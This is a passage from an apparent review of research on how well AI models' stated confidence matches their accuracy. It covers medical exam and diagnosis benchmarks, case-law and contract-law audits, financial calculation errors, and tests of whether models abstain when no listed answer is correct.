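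The three models are now old, and most participants were laypeople. Terranova and colleagues' work with newer open models supports the same conclusion, since the confidence people read into hedges didn't match the models' internal confidence. But their participants judged how confident sentences sounded and didn't have to decide whether to believe them.

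## Clinical questions with a known answer

Most evidence on calibration in medicine comes from exam questions, which have an official answer and a short list of options. The two largest comparisons of models cover systems from 2024 or earlier, which newer ones have since replaced, but the differences between their results are still instructive.

### Two large studies of older models

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on licensing exams in internal medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, psychiatry, paediatrics and general surgery. GPT-4 rephrased each of the 655 questions twice, which made 1,965 items in total. Each model picked an answer and divided 100 percentage points of confidence among the four options.

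Weaker models tended to be more confident. Across models and specialties, accuracy correlated at −0.40 with mean confidence in correct answers. GPT-4o was right 74% of the time with a mean confidence of 63%, while Qwen2-7B, a small open model, was right 46% of the time with a mean confidence of 76%. By the paper's figures, four of the five most accurate models were underconfident on average, though it treats overconfidence as the main danger. Seven of the other models were overconfident by 18 to 34 percentage points.

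The 12 models were hardly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, averaging 76.1% and 74.4% respectively. The widest gap in the paper's table is 5.9 points, for the larger Llama 3 model, although the maximum in the abstract is GPT-4o's 5.4. Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong. Omar and colleagues did not calculate AUROC, but the averages and spreads of GPT-4o's confidence ratings imply a value of about 0.60 if the ratings were roughly bell-shaped.

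*Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025; published in npj Gut and Liver in 2026) tested 48 models on the 300 questions of a 2022 self-assessment exam for gastroenterologists. The exam is behind a paywall, so models are less likely to have seen it in training. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

In this study, mean confidence was higher than accuracy for every model. The most accurate, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, got 82% right with a mean confidence rating of 9.15 and had the lowest ECE, at 0.10. Its AUROC was only 0.58, and no model exceeded 0.63. It also had the best Brier score, at 0.157, but assigning 82% confidence to every answer would have scored better, at 0.150.

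Accurate and inaccurate models gave similar confidence ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 74% of the time with a mean rating of 8.60, and a compressed version of the smaller Llama 3 model was right 30% of the time with a mean rating of 8.65. Their ECEs were 0.12 and 0.61, almost entirely because of the difference in accuracy. Naderi and colleagues also examined how six models did on questions that people found harder, measured by the share of human test-takers who had answered each one correctly. As that share fell, the models' accuracy fell but their confidence stayed flat.

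At least nine models took part in both studies, and all nine were more confident in the second. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Accuracy, five specialties | Confidence, points divided among options | Accuracy, gastroenterology | Confidence, single rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 63% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 70% | 74% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 84% | 67% | 90% |
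| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 55% | 84% |
| Qwen2-72B | 58% | 58% | 57% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49% | 82% | 48% | 86% |

GPT-4o was equally accurate on both exams, but it was 11 points underconfident on one and 15 points overconfident on the other. This is probably partly because a model that has to divide points among the answers gives some to each alternative, while a model that gives a single rating can ignore the alternatives. The gastroenterology prompt also told models to act as experts, which Xu and colleagues found raises stated confidence. The questions differed too, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

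The two studies agree much better on discrimination. GPT-4o's AUROC in gastroenterology was 0.60, the same as the value implied by the other study. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025) gives an example of such weak discrimination. GPT-4o gave a confidence of 8 or more to 165 of its 166 right answers and to 67 of its 71 wrong ones. The difference is statistically significant, but a reviewer who checked only the answers rated below 8 would have found four errors and missed 67. The model's token probabilities held better information about its accuracy, since Bentegeac and colleagues got much better discrimination from them.

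### From GPT-5 to GPT-6

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o with five newer models. They drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a large collection of medical-school questions. After a model answered a question, they used a second prompt to show it the question and its answer and ask how certain the answer was, from 0 to 100.

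| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

GPT-5's expected calibration error (ECE) was half of GPT-4o's. Accuracy cannot explain all the differences in the table, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini were equally accurate but had ECEs of 0.060 and 0.091. Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than both but had a higher ECE than either, which Boie and colleagues attribute to overconfidence.

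The best two models may be closer to perfect calibration than their figures suggest. Boie and colleagues calculated ECE within each specialty and then averaged it, and with only 100 questions per specialty, chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of roughly 0.03. Chance may also have inflated the lowest specialty average, 0.041 in dermatology. Social and preventive medicine had the highest average, 0.141, and the models were consistently overconfident there. That may reflect harder questions or more debatable official answers, since the study controlled for neither. The study also reports no AUROC, so it doesn't show whether the newer models' confidence would help identify their mistakes.

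By the time of GPT-6, exam questions had become almost too easy to test calibration. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Sol for the probability of each option in 172 rheumatology questions from Spain's entrance exam for specialist training. It got all but one right, in both Spanish and English, with a mean confidence of 98.8%. The exception was a question on preventing hip fractures, where the official answer is more than a decade old and may no longer match current practice.

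Some recent models are underconfident on easy material. GPT-6 Luna, a sibling of Sol that the researchers ran through an interface returning only probabilities, got 97.7% of the Spanish exam right with a mean confidence of 91% to 93%. Outside medicine, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four of its question types, which included mathematics and spatial puzzles. But newer models do not always score better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score of the 15 models in that study (0.367), worse than Google's older 2.5 generation.

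### Diagnostic cases

The same models are overconfident again when they diagnose difficult cases. Madrid-García and colleagues also used RheumBench, a set of 70 case descriptions, most from published reports. Each came with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses, and the main analysis covers the 52 cases where the list included the right one. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) gave GPT-6 Sol another 915 published cases from DiagnosisArena, with four options each, and 34 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with six.

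| Test of GPT-6 Sol | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rheumatology exam, 172 questions | 99.4% | 98.8% | −1 point | Only one error |
| RheumBench, 52 cases | 76.9% | 81.4% | 4 points | 0.87 |
| DiagnosisArena, 915 cases | 82.4% | 90.8% | 8 points | 0.77 |
| *New England Journal* cases, 34 cases | 82.4% | 94.4% | 12 points | Too few cases |

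The RheumBench gap could be chance, because with 52 cases the true accuracy could be anywhere from 64% to 86%. The DiagnosisArena gap is too large to be chance. Still, GPT-6 Sol's confidence is far more useful than the older models' ratings were. On RheumBench, all 23 answers with a stated confidence of at least 90% were right. On DiagnosisArena, 71% of its answers had a stated confidence of at least 90%, and 91% of those were right. The other 9% were about 58 errors, a little over a third of all its errors on the set.

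The rheumatology study tested nine set-ups, counting GPT-6 Sol with and without reasoning as two. Confidence minus accuracy was higher on the cases than on the exam in all nine. The hard-easy effect makes such a shift likely whatever its cause, as Merkle showed, but the size of the shift varied a lot. GPT-6 Sol without reasoning stayed almost perfectly calibrated on average. Jev, a model from TypeSafe, went from no overconfidence on the English exam to 16 points on the cases, and Microsoft-Decision-1 went from 7 points to 33.

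TypeSafe trained Jev specifically to give calibrated probabilities. Jev is one of a new class of "decision models", which choose from a fixed list and return a probability for each option without writing any text. Its calibration training evidently did not carry over to complex cases. On DiagnosisArena, its AUROC was 0.65, and about a quarter of the answers to which it assigned a probability of 90% or more were wrong.

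The same probability can correspond to different accuracy in different models. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 13 decision models on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Among answers to which the models assigned a probability of 90% or more, the error rate ranged from 1.7% for Jev to 12.8% for Solar Decide Flash. Jev and Solar Decide both had a mean probability of about 98% on these answers, but Jev was right 98% of the time and Solar Decide 89%. A hospital that sets its review threshold using one model would have to reset it after switching to another.

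These case collections may exaggerate the overconfidence a doctor would see in an ordinary clinic. DiagnosisArena removed cases that language models solved easily and built the wrong options from reasoning models' mistakes. This lowers accuracy by design, and confidence may not fall with it. However, most of the cases were public before the models' training ended, so some correct diagnoses may come from memory.

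### When there is no list of options

One objection to all these tests is that a list with one right answer removes most of the uncertainty in real diagnosis. In probability terms, the chance that a diagnosis *d* is right is

$$P(d) = P(d \mid \text{list contains the answer}) \times P(\text{list contains the answer})$$

On an exam, the second factor is 1. In a clinic, it depends on whether anyone has thought of the right condition.

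In 18 of RheumBench's 70 cases, none of the candidate diagnoses, which other AI systems had proposed, was right. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy was 77% with those cases excluded and 57% with them counted as errors. Its mean confidence was 81%, which is 4 points above the first figure and 24 points above the second. Removing the list of options also makes diagnosis much harder. OpenAI's o1 was right on 62% of DiagnosisArena's cases with four options and on 31% without them, as Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho note.

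Exam results would therefore understate overconfidence unless models' confidence fell along with their accuracy. In the original RheumBench study, ten systems proposed diagnoses in their own words. The best system ranked the right diagnosis first in 57% of cases, and every system's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy. Shin and colleagues found almost no relationship between older models' confidence and the quality of their free-text answers about radiology reports, with a correlation of at most 0.12. Claude 3.5 Sonnet expressed high confidence in 61.5% of its most serious errors, the lowest share of any model tested, while Grok did so in 100%.

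Doctors gather information in stages. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated this with an oral exam and found that models' confidence often rose as they received more information about a patient, whether or not their diagnosis was right. The better models did adjust when their initial hypotheses were incomplete.

Models seem to struggle most with the early stages of diagnosis. In a 2026 study in JAMA Network Open, Rao, Esmail and Lee tested 21 models on 29 written cases and concluded that ordinary benchmarks hide important gaps in reasoning. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) reports that the models were good at naming the final diagnosis but poor at drawing up and keeping open a broad differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. This finding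 concerns accuracy, but a model that considers too few conditions will also tend to put too much probability on the ones it has.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports some contrary evidence from an experiment that varied the strength of the clinical evidence in otherwise controlled cases. A medical model became more confident as the evidence got stronger and less confident when key information was missing. It was also more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, even after the researchers accounted for the strength of the evidence. Confidence can still be too high even when it responds to the facts of a case, as in LifeEval.

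Exams can also understate overconfidence because they reward familiar patterns. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduced 100 multiple-choice questions in which the usual association leads to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which suggests a brain bleed, but the patient has no brain. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52% right. The researchers ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days each time, and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed. Even the leading models of late 2024 were overconfident. The results show a way models can fail, but because the questions are deliberately misleading, they don't measure how often this would happen in a clinic.

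### Comparison with doctors

Doctors are not perfectly calibrated either, so it is useful to compare models' calibration with theirs, but most studies that include both compare only accuracy. Five physicians averaged 66% on Kim and colleagues' questions, but the researchers did not ask them how sure they were. On 33 of the *New England Journal* cases, an average of 31% of readers' votes went to the right diagnosis, far below GPT-6 Sol's score. Those polls drew more than 273,000 votes from readers of unknown expertise and did not record their confidence.

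*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared the confidence of three models and dermatologists on 318 cases photographed by patients. Across all the diagnoses they listed, the models' average confidence was 3.0 to 3.2 out of 5, while the dermatologists' was 2.65. The models' confidence in their first choice was higher, at 4.1 to 4.2, and it barely changed on the cases that dermatologists found difficult. A clinic that referred patients only when the model reported low confidence would fail to refer many of the cases where a specialist would hesitate. But the dermatologists' own diagnoses served as the reference, so the comparison can't show whether their lower confidence was better calibrated.

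An epilepsy study avoids this problem by using the outcome of surgery as its reference. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* (Dani, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight older models could identify where in the brain a patient's seizures began from a description of the symptoms. The correct region was one whose removal had stopped the seizures. For 81 descriptions, two neurologists, like the models, gave each of seven regions a likelihood from 0% to 100%. With the best prompts, the models' accuracy came close to the neurologists'. The shared format also allows a direct comparison of calibration, but two neurologists, both of whom co-wrote the paper, are too few to represent their profession.

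## Legal and financial questions with a known answer

Many legal and financial questions have an answer on record, such as which judge wrote an opinion or how fast a company's revenue grew. The main studies of models' confidence on these questions measure it with different signals, so their results are hard to compare.

### American case law

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models about 15,000 American federal cases, 5,000 each from the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts. On questions whose answers they could check against court records, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 fell in between.

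To estimate confidence, they compared each answer with ten more answers to the same question:

$$c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_k = a_0]$$

Here *a*₀ is the model's most likely answer, the *a_k* are *K* answers sampled with more randomness (*K* is 10 in this study), and the sum is the number of samples that match *a*₀. The measure is a form of agreement, except that *a*₀ stays fixed even if most of the samples contradict it.

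Every model was overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) over all the checkable questions was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. GPT-4 was the most accurate model but ranked third in calibration. In 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues also found that the most accurate of their 15 models on general questions was not the best calibrated.

PaLM 2's low ECE is less impressive than it looks. When asked for the citation of a district court case, it was wrong practically every time. Its ten samples also hardly ever matched its answer, so its measured confidence was about as low as its accuracy, which gave it a nearly perfect ECE of 0.002.

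The table shows GPT-4's results on the four questions for which the researchers measured calibration at all three levels of court.

| Question to GPT-4 | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does this case exist? | 20% wrong, ECE 0.126 | 24% wrong, ECE 0.124 | 17% wrong, ECE 0.074 |
| Which court decided it? | 0% wrong, ECE 0.000 | 49% wrong, ECE 0.362 | 83% wrong, ECE 0.133 |
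| What is its citation? | 62% wrong, ECE 0.113 | 73% wrong, ECE 0.143 | 61% wrong, ECE 0.104 |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% wrong, ECE 0.443 | 95% wrong, ECE 0.349 | 92% wrong, ECE 0.302 |

Dahl and colleagues conclude that calibration was worse on complex questions and at lower courts. Their figures only partly support the claim about courts. GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) was higher for district courts than for the Supreme Court on one of the four questions, and across all four models it was higher in 6 of 16 comparisons. Every model's ECE was higher for district courts on only one question, which asked which court had decided the case. For Supreme Court cases, the prompt effectively contained the answer to that question, because the citation referred to a series of volumes that prints only that court's decisions.

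The models were less accurate overall on cases from lower courts, but their confidence sometimes fell too. On questions about who wrote an opinion, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 20% for Supreme Court cases to 8% for district court cases. If all of its miscalibration was overconfidence, its average confidence fell by more percentage points, from about 64% to 38%. Its answers varied more on the district court cases.

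Calibration was not always worse on more complex questions. When asked whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed with each other, GPT-4 was wrong 46% of the time, close to guessing, and its ECE was 0.369. Its ECE was even higher on the supposedly simple question of who wrote a Supreme Court opinion. Dahl and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to name the most prominent judges. Llama 2, for example, named Justice Joseph Story far too often.

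A model that falls back on a famous name tends to repeat the same wrong answer, which makes it look confident. An invented citation is a string of numbers that can easily change between attempts. That variation presumably explains why GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) was much lower on Supreme Court citations, even though it got 62% of them wrong.

Adjusting the confidence scores afterwards with a standard statistical method generally lowered ECE, especially for GPT-4 and Llama 2. But Llama 2's adjusted confidence never exceeded 30%, so users would mainly learn from the scores to distrust all its answers.

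Newer models have since replaced all four, and many legal tools now look up sources before answering. Magesh and Surani (2025) note that companies such as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have claimed to reduce or even solve the problem of invented law. Dahl and colleagues expected databases to fix, or at least hide, errors on simple factual questions, but warned that looking up sources would work less well when a court had overruled a case or when courts disagreed.

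### Three chatbots on Indian contract law

An audit from early 2026 suggests that changes in the law still cause confident errors, even in a chatbot that searches the web. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* tested ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Meta AI in WhatsApp, and Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers. The researchers wrote 60 scenarios from the facts of established cases and removed names, dates and places that might identify the cases. Each chatbot had to give a verdict, a statutory authority and a confidence score from 1 to 10 for every scenario.

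Ten scenarios involved a 2018 amendment to Indian law and related developments. Before the amendment, courts had discretion over whether to order someone to carry out a contract. Now they must order this, with some exceptions.

| | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right on 50 cases of established contract law | 46 | 40 | 36 |
| Right on 10 cases about the amendment | 7 | 6 | 5 |
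| Accuracy on all 60 | 88.3% | 76.7% | 68.3% |
| Mean confidence, out of 10 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| Wrong answers | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| Wrong answers with confidence of 9 or 10 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| High-confidence error rate | 6.7% | 15.0% | 31.7% |

In one scenario, a seller broke a contract, and the buyer immediately paid someone else to complete the deal and sued the seller for the cost. The buyer should lose, because the amended law requires at least 30 days' written notice first. Perplexity's answer gave a made-up notice period of seven days. In another scenario, Meta AI's answer treated the amendment's effect on older contracts as settled, with a confidence of 10. The answer did not account for the Supreme Court's 2024 recall of its 2022 ruling on that question.

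The paper suggests that the chatbots learned more from the many judgments under the old rule than from the newer statute. This is plausible, but the researchers couldn't look inside the chatbots to test it. The drop in accuracy is also uncertain, because each chatbot got only one more case wrong on the amendment than on the ten cases about damages and contract terms.

The prompt may have raised the confidence scores. It assigned the chatbots the role of a judge of Supreme Court rank and required a definitive verdict, and Xu and colleagues found that expert roles increase stated confidence. Meta AI may also have produced the score as just another part of the format. After the last case, it generated 30 more scenarios, each with a verdict, an invented authority and a high confidence score.

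The high-confidence error rate measures risk, as the paper acknowledges, and does not show whether a chatbot is calibrated. It counts confident wrong answers but not confident right ones. A model that gave 90% confidence to all 60 answers and got 54 right would be perfectly calibrated, but its rate would be 10%, worse than ChatGPT's. A model that rated every answer 8 out of 10 and got them all wrong would have a rate of zero.

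Reading a score of 9.4 out of 10 as 94% still allows a rough comparison. By that measure, ChatGPT was overconfident by about 6 percentage points, Perplexity by 11 and Meta AI by 23, though with only 60 cases, ChatGPT's gap could be chance. The scores would also have been a poor guide to which answers needed checking. A lawyer who checked only answers rated below 9 would have found three of ChatGPT's seven errors, five of Perplexity's 14 and none of Meta AI's 19.

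The study surveyed 380 Indian law students about their experience and habits. It did not show them any chatbot answers to judge, so it did not test whether people can spot such errors. About 79% said they had come across a case invented by AI, including 42% who had done so several times. Students who had done so several times gave themselves an average of 4.2 out of 5 for checking citations, compared with 2.8 among those who had never come across an invented case.

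The paper suggests that bad experiences make students careful, but careful students may also find more fakes, since someone who never checks citations will rarely discover that one is invented. Among the students, 52.6% said they checked AI answers only sometimes, and 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. Even a careful citation check could miss a real statute that the chatbot had misapplied.

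### Calculations from company filings

In finance, the most detailed evidence comes from questions about companies' annual reports. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested three small open models on FinQA, a set of questions that financial analysts wrote about large American companies' filings from 1999 to 2019. The model receives an excerpt with a table, finds one to three figures in it and uses them to calculate something, such as a growth rate. It doesn't need to recall facts about the company.

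Wang measured confidence with the same formula as Dahl and colleagues, using eight repeats, and called an answer confident if all eight matched it.

| | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on about 6,100 questions | 70% | 68% | 60% |
| Answers that all eight repeats matched | 82% | 72% | 36% |
| Share of those answers that were wrong | 23% | 20% | 15% |
| Share of all errors that were unanimous | 62% | 44% | 13% |

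Unanimous answers have a measured confidence of 100%, so the third row shows how overconfident the models were in those answers. Qwen was the most accurate of the three models, but most of its errors were unanimous. Although Llama made more errors than Qwen, the agreement among its answers predicted them much better, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.65 for Qwen.

Other signals did little to identify the unanimous errors. Wang tried token probabilities and P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct. Among unanimous answers, the best of these signals had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.62, depending on the model.

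A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations, did better, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77. A reviewer who checked the fifth of Qwen's answers that the probe rated most likely to be wrong would find 45% of its errors, compared with 37% using P(True). But in a smaller test, a probe on an untrained copy of Qwen reached 0.63 from surface features of the text alone. The probes' AUROC also fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when Wang moved them between FinQA and another set of financial questions.

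Wang also sorted the unanimous errors by type. In 38% to 53% of them, the model had found the right figures but miscalculated. In another 27% to 38%, it had missed a figure it needed, for example by reading the wrong year. About one in nine had the right size but the wrong sign, which can make a fall in profit look like a rise.

Token probabilities and P(True) were worst at detecting calculation and sign errors. Even a combination of the two had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.56 for wrong calculations and 0.47 to 0.61 for wrong signs, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for missing figures. A model that divides by the wrong year's revenue can still write out every step in fluent, predictable text.

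Some of the apparent errors may be correct answers. Wang's automatic grader allowed a 2% difference and accepted both percentages and decimals, but an estimated 4% to 6% of its grades were still wrong, including some that marked wrong answers as correct. Unanimous errors were less common, at 4% to 7% of all answers, in TAT-QA, a set of shorter and simpler questions about annual reports.

### Other financial questions

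Studies of other financial tasks are narrower still. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) examined how well confidence estimates work when models pick out names of companies and other entities in financial text. Simple probability scores were hard to beat on the kind of text the models had been prepared for, but not on other kinds. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) extends the work to charts and notes that earlier finance studies of when a model should decline to answer had covered only text.

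Neither study tested knowledge of tax rules, accounting standards, professional exam material or investment products, so they leave out much of what people ask about money. Wang did not ask models to state their confidence as a percentage, and the study of entity names excluded such percentages because earlier work had found small models overconfident when they stated their confidence. Wang's models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and Wang turned off Qwen's reasoning mode, so the results are weak evidence of how often the leading models of late 2026 would repeat a wrong calculation.

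Widely used financial benchmarks measure accuracy rather than calibration. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) describes several that use company filings, including FinanceBench and SECQUE. They test whether models can find figures, calculate with them and interpret tables.

### A benchmark that penalizes wrong answers

There is indirect evidence about current models from a benchmark that lets them decline to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced 6,000 factual questions in six fields, including law, business and health. One example asks which county contained a farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas case. Models have to answer from memory, and the prompt tells them that it is better to admit they don't know than to give a wrong answer. The score is

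$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

where partly right answers and abstentions count as zero. A model with a probability *p* of being right can expect to gain *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, by answering. It should therefore answer whenever *p* is above 50%. This tests whether a model can tell if it is more likely to be right than wrong, which is much less than calibration requires.

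In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. GPT-5 got more answers right (39% against 36%), but it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not get right.

Scores have risen quickly since then. GPT-6 Astra led an earlier 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with a score of 44. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 67, even though the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

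Much of this improvement comes from greater knowledge. Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, so a score of 67 means that it gets about 12% wrong and abstains or is partly right on about 9%. Wrong answers therefore make up more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. For Claude 4.1 Opus in 2025, the share was about half. The questions have changed, so the comparison isn't precise, but it doesn't suggest that the leading model has become better at abstaining instead of giving a wrong answer.

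Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon are much more cautious, giving a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions they don't get right. But a low rate does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, presumably because it declines most questions.

Artificial Analysis publishes its results by field only as colour charts that compare models within each field, without scores. The charts show which models do relatively well in law, but not whether models are more reliable in law than in business, a category much broader than finance. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health, so the best model overall was not the best in every field.

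### Where confidence is least reliable

Dahl and colleagues mostly tested what models remembered about legal cases, while FinQA gives the model the financial document needed to answer the question. As a result, the evidence on jurisdiction, date and obscurity comes mainly from law, and the evidence on arithmetic comes from finance.

The evidence is strongest for arithmetic, because Wang tested thousands of questions and found the same weakness in three models. When asked again, the models often gave the same wrong answer, and token probabilities were of little use for detecting the error.

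Outdated law may be just as dangerous, but the evidence is much weaker. The Indian audit had only ten cases on the amendment. Dahl and colleagues found more errors on the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases than on those from the 1950s and 1960s, but that result is about accuracy, not confidence. Tax allowances and rates change often, so a model could confidently repeat last year's figure, just as a chatbot repeats an old legal rule. Wang's study can't test this because its questions use arithmetic conventions that didn't change over the years it covers.

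Models are less accurate on obscure questions, but obscurity affects their calibration less consistently. Three of the four models made far fewer errors on the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases. GPT-4 sometimes gave varied answers on obscure cases, which signalled its uncertainty. Confidence seems less reliable when the model has an obvious wrong answer to repeat, such as a famous judge, an old rule or a plausible formula.

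Dahl and colleagues found that language models were more accurate on cases from the federal appeals circuits that include California and New York than on cases from circuits in the middle of the country. Accuracy was lowest for the Washington, D.C., circuit, despite its influence. Dahl and colleagues did not report calibration by circuit, so it is unclear whether the models were less confident where they made more mistakes.

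## Recognizing a missing answer and the limits of one's own knowledge

A model should sometimes decline to answer a question because the material supports no answer. If someone removes cefalexin from the list of antibiotics for the woman who is 38 weeks pregnant, none of the three remaining drugs suits her, and a good model would assess the options and point this out. In other cases an answer exists but the model never learned it, as may happen with the dose of a rarely used drug. To decline rather than guess, the model has to judge its own knowledge.

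The two abilities overlap, because a model that can't identify cefalexin as the right drug will have trouble noticing when it is missing from the options. Researchers usually test whether models notice a missing answer by removing the correct option from exam questions. They test whether models can judge their own knowledge by asking them to predict whether they will answer correctly, or by using material the models are unlikely to have learned.

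### Court holdings with the right one removed

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) used CaseHOLD, a set of excerpts from US court opinions. When judges cite a case, they often add its holding, the legal point it decided, in brackets. CaseHOLD blanks out the holding, and the model has to pick it from five candidates. The four wrong candidates are similarly worded holdings from other cases.

Demir added a sixth option for cases where none of the listed holdings was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, chosen at random, Demir also replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so that "none" became the correct answer. Demir tested six ordinary generative models and four decision models, including Jev.

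| Model | Accuracy on original items | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when the right holding was there | Difference in abstention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Generative models** | | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% | 58 points |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% | 31 points |
| Mistral Small | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% | 27 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% | 30 points |
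| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% | 16 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 12 points |
| **Decision models** | | | | |
| Jev | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 44 points |
| d1-ultra | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% | 50 points |
| pplx-decider | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% | 42 points |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% | 30 points |

The last column shows the abstention rate on items without a correct holding minus the rate on items with one. A model that abstained at random would score zero, no matter how often it abstained.

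The generative models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the items where none was right, which makes a holding they name much less trustworthy. GPT-6 Luna was right on 78% of the original items, but its rates in the altered test imply that the holdings it named there were right only about 59% of the time.

Stated confidence would have been little help in spotting wrong answers. In a pilot with 1,000 of the items, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna for its confidence as well as its answer. When none of the listed holdings was correct, the model still picked one 60% of the time, with a mean confidence of 91% in those wrong picks. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same items.

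These models knew a good deal of case law. In a separate check on 406 items, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right holding 74% of the time when it saw only the case citation. That knowledge should have helped it notice when the right holding was missing.

These error rates may not apply to the best models. Most of the generative models were low-cost versions, and Demir ran them at the lowest reasoning setting above none and had them answer with only an option's letter. More reasoning might not have helped, though. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include unknown answers, false premises and outdated information. They found that larger models were little better at abstaining, and Demir notes their finding that training models to reason can make abstention worse.

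Some of the altered items may also be hard for anyone. In one, a court had declined to create a new remedy for the person appealing, and all six generative models chose a replacement holding about remedies that a litigant had sought too late. A lawyer who didn't know the cited case might have chosen it too, but Demir didn't test lawyers, so the study can't show how low an error rate is realistic.

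### Medical questions with the answer removed

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) ran two tests on 500 medical-school questions from the MedMCQA collection. In one, they left the questions and options unchanged but added warnings of varying strength. The mildest was that some clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest was that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis, with an instruction to answer cautiously. In the other test, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

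| Model | Accuracy and confidence, no warning | Accuracy and confidence, strongest warning | Abstained, right option removed | Mean confidence, right option removed | Wrong with confidence above 80%, right option removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 82.8%, 80.9% | 83.6%, 79.8% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4%, 90.9% | 80.4%, 89.5% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6%, 90.1% | 68.2%, 86.0% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
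| Llama 3 8B | 75.0%, 90.8% | 75.0%, 89.5% | 15.6% | 97.0% | 82.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8%, 98.7% | 49.6%, 97.1% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

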